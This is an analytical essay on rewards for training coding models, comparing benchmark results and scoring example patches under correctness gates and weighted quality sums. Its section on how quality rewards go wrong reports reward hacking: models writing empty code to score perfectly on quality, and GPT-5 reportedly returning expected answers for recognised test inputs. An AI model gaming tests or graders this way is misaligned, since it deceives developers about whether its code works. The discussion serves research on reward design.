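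The results for Cognition's next model, SWE-2, help show whether the company was merely training for its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1, compared with 44.2% for its starting model, Kimi K3. On version 2.0, which Cognition published almost seven weeks after releasing SWE-2, the two scored 23.9% and 17.7%. SWE-2's lead of about six points on both versions suggests that it hadn't simply learned the older tasks. But Cognition wrote both versions and may have applied the same standards in training.

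SWE-2.1 then gained 17 points over SWE-2 on version 2.0. Cognition attributes much of its coding progress to general intelligence and long tasks, and SWE-2.1 gained even more on Terminal-Bench 4.1. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce code that meets maintainers' criteria more often, but they don't show how much a reward for quality contributed.

### Three patches and three rewards

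A small example shows how the choice of reward changes which code training favors. Suppose that an online shop has started to hold sales, and an agent has to write a function that returns the sale price of an item if there is one and the normal price otherwise. The first patch does this and nothing else:

```python
def current_price(item):
    if item.sale_price is None:
        return item.price
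    return item.sale_price
```

The cluttered patch also works, but it has a needless comment, two redundant checks and a silent fallback:

```python
def current_price(item):
    # Get the current price
    try:
        if item is not None and hasattr(item, "price"):
            if item.sale_price is None:
                return item.price
            return item.sale_price
        return 0
    except Exception:
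        return 0
```

The last patch is empty:

```python
def current_price(item):
    pass
```

Suppose the tests use only ordinary items, so the plain and cluttered patches pass every test and the empty patch passes none. A quality grader gives the plain patch 0.9 and the cluttered patch 0.3. It gives the empty patch 1.0 because there is nothing in it to criticize. These scores are invented for illustration.

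One way to use them is a correctness gate followed by a deduction. A patch that fails any test gets 0, and a patch that passes them all gets

`1 − 0.5 × (1 − quality)`

Another way is to add everything up. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) uses this formula, in which each part runs from 0 to 1:

`0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality`

The format score measures whether the model put its code in one properly marked block, as it did for all three patches. Correctness is the share of tests a patch passes.

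| Patch | Tests alone | Gate, then deduction | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cluttered | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Tests alone can't distinguish the plain patch from the cluttered one. The gate with a deduction ranks the plain patch first, the cluttered one second and the empty one last, as a developer would want. The weighted sum gives the two working patches the same scores as the gate does, but it ranks the empty patch above the cluttered one.

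The deduction corresponds to `c` in the two-style calculation, but its effect in GRPO depends on how hard the task is. Suppose every attempt at a task passes the tests, and half are plain and half are cluttered. If the reward depends only on the tests, every attempt scores 1 and the group provides no training signal. With the deduction, the average score is 0.80, and plain attempts score 0.15 above it and cluttered ones 0.15 below. GRPO rescales these differences to +1 and −1, so a deduction of just 0.01 would have the same effect.

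On a harder task, suppose that four attempts are plain, four are cluttered and eight fail. The plain patches now get about +1.3, the cluttered ones +0.6 and the failures −1. Training still makes the cluttered style more likely, though less strongly than the plain one. If the model can't write a plain patch that passes, but sometimes passes with a fallback, the fallback scores 0.65 and a failure scores 0. A gate with a modest deduction is therefore weakest on difficult tasks, where adding a fallback can raise the reward most. Zhu and colleagues' reward avoids this for large edits by scoring them below a failure, but a two-line fallback would usually be too small to trigger that.

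### How quality rewards go wrong

Models have produced output like the empty patch in practice. Kadam describes a model that learned to write empty code or only comments when its reward depended only on quality. In another study in the review, nearly empty output got a perfect score on a standard maintainability index, and a scanner found no bad patterns in it.

A correctness gate prevents this only if its tests reject wrong patches. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* audited three public collections of training tasks and found that nearly a third accepted a wrong patch. Removing those tasks or strengthening their tests made the trained models more accurate on new problems. With weak tests, a short wrong patch can score higher than a longer correct one, so the deduction for clutter may push the model towards code that does too little.

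A model can also write code just for the tests, for example by returning the expected answer whenever it recognizes a tested input. According to Kadam, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the tasks in a benchmark designed to detect this. Such code passes the tests, and it can be short and tidy enough to lose no reward for quality. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as the previous model and found that this led to more reward hacking, which it diagnosed with monitoring tools.

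Quality graders can also disagree with people. Kadam cites a study in which human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, a code scanner, and another in which a model judge's scores for Python readability had almost no correlation with human ratings. The judge in Kadam's own experiments agreed moderately well with three software engineers. But model judges may also give longer answers higher scores, which would partly offset a deduction for clutter.

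The training methods that Kadam tested clearly beat keeping the best of several programs only on the scanner's own count of problems. The same was true of sending a scanner's findings back to the model. The review recommends combining a correctness gate with an evaluation that uses a different measure from the reward, and finds that few studies do both.

Rubrics can avoid some of these problems because they can take the project into account. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a project and write a list of criteria for each task. Some criteria required edits to be small and local, and others covered the task's requirements and how the code should run. The researchers used the rubrics to choose the best of 16 patches, not to train a model. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the patches, the chosen patch solved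 54.2% of tasks, compared with 39.6% for a random choice.

For patches that passed the project's tests but scored poorly on the rubric, GPT-5 judged 54% of the objections useful and 46% not, for example because they required one particular fix. The useful objections often concerned an edge case that the patch didn't handle. A model trained with such a rubric would learn to handle more edge cases, which is good if those cases can occur. But if the model that writes the rubric also overestimates what can go wrong, the reward would encourage the redundant checks it was supposed to remove.

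FrontierCode 2.0 has a similar tension because its new criteria put more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Maintainers wrote the criteria for their own projects, so the criteria are less likely to require guards against cases that can't happen. But a developer who rewarded thoroughness in general, without project-specific criteria, could easily teach a model to add guards everywhere.

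### Effects on error handling and clues to the cause

None of these results separates exception handlers or fallbacks from other clutter. Cognition named excessive try-catch blocks as the problem but published only overall scores. None of Cosine's deductions is specifically for exception handlers. Zhu and colleagues labelled checks and fallbacks in repairs written by leading models, but not in those written by the models they trained.

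The Kevin project's ban on `try` and `except` is still the most direct penalty on handlers, but it would be far too strict for ordinary software, where some handlers are necessary.

If a new reward did reduce defensive bloat, that wouldn't prove that the old reward had caused it, because training can suppress a habit whether the model learned it from human code or under the old reward. The effect on the pass rate is more informative. If extra code had been helping a model pass its tests, penalizing that code should make the model fail more often. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment the model failed less often, so the extra code apparently wasn't helping it pass.

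This is only weak evidence against the idea that defensive code spreads because it rescues failing programs, since the functions were short and unlikely to encounter the missing packages and unreliable services that make fallbacks useful. The penalty may also have helped the model find the right answer, which was always a small edit.

The experiment better supports another part of the test-reward view, that tests alone do little to discourage clutter. A model trained only to pass tests still made edits almost four times as excessive as those of a model that was also penalized for edit size. But the comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it can't show whether training on tests made the edits larger or just failed to shrink them.

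Models also seem able to drop some of this default habit when asked. Across 50 model settings, asking them to keep as much of the original code as possible in a fix cut the average excess by a third and slightly raised the pass rate. This result fits the view that models misjudge what the user wants, but it doesn't explain where they learned to prefer the larger fix.

Zhu and colleagues could settle part of this by applying their labels for checks and fallbacks to repairs from three models they already have: the untrained model, the model trained only on tests, and the model trained on tests and edit size. If the model trained only on tests added more checks and fallbacks than the untrained model on the same bugs, that would be direct evidence that a reward for passing tests makes code more defensive.
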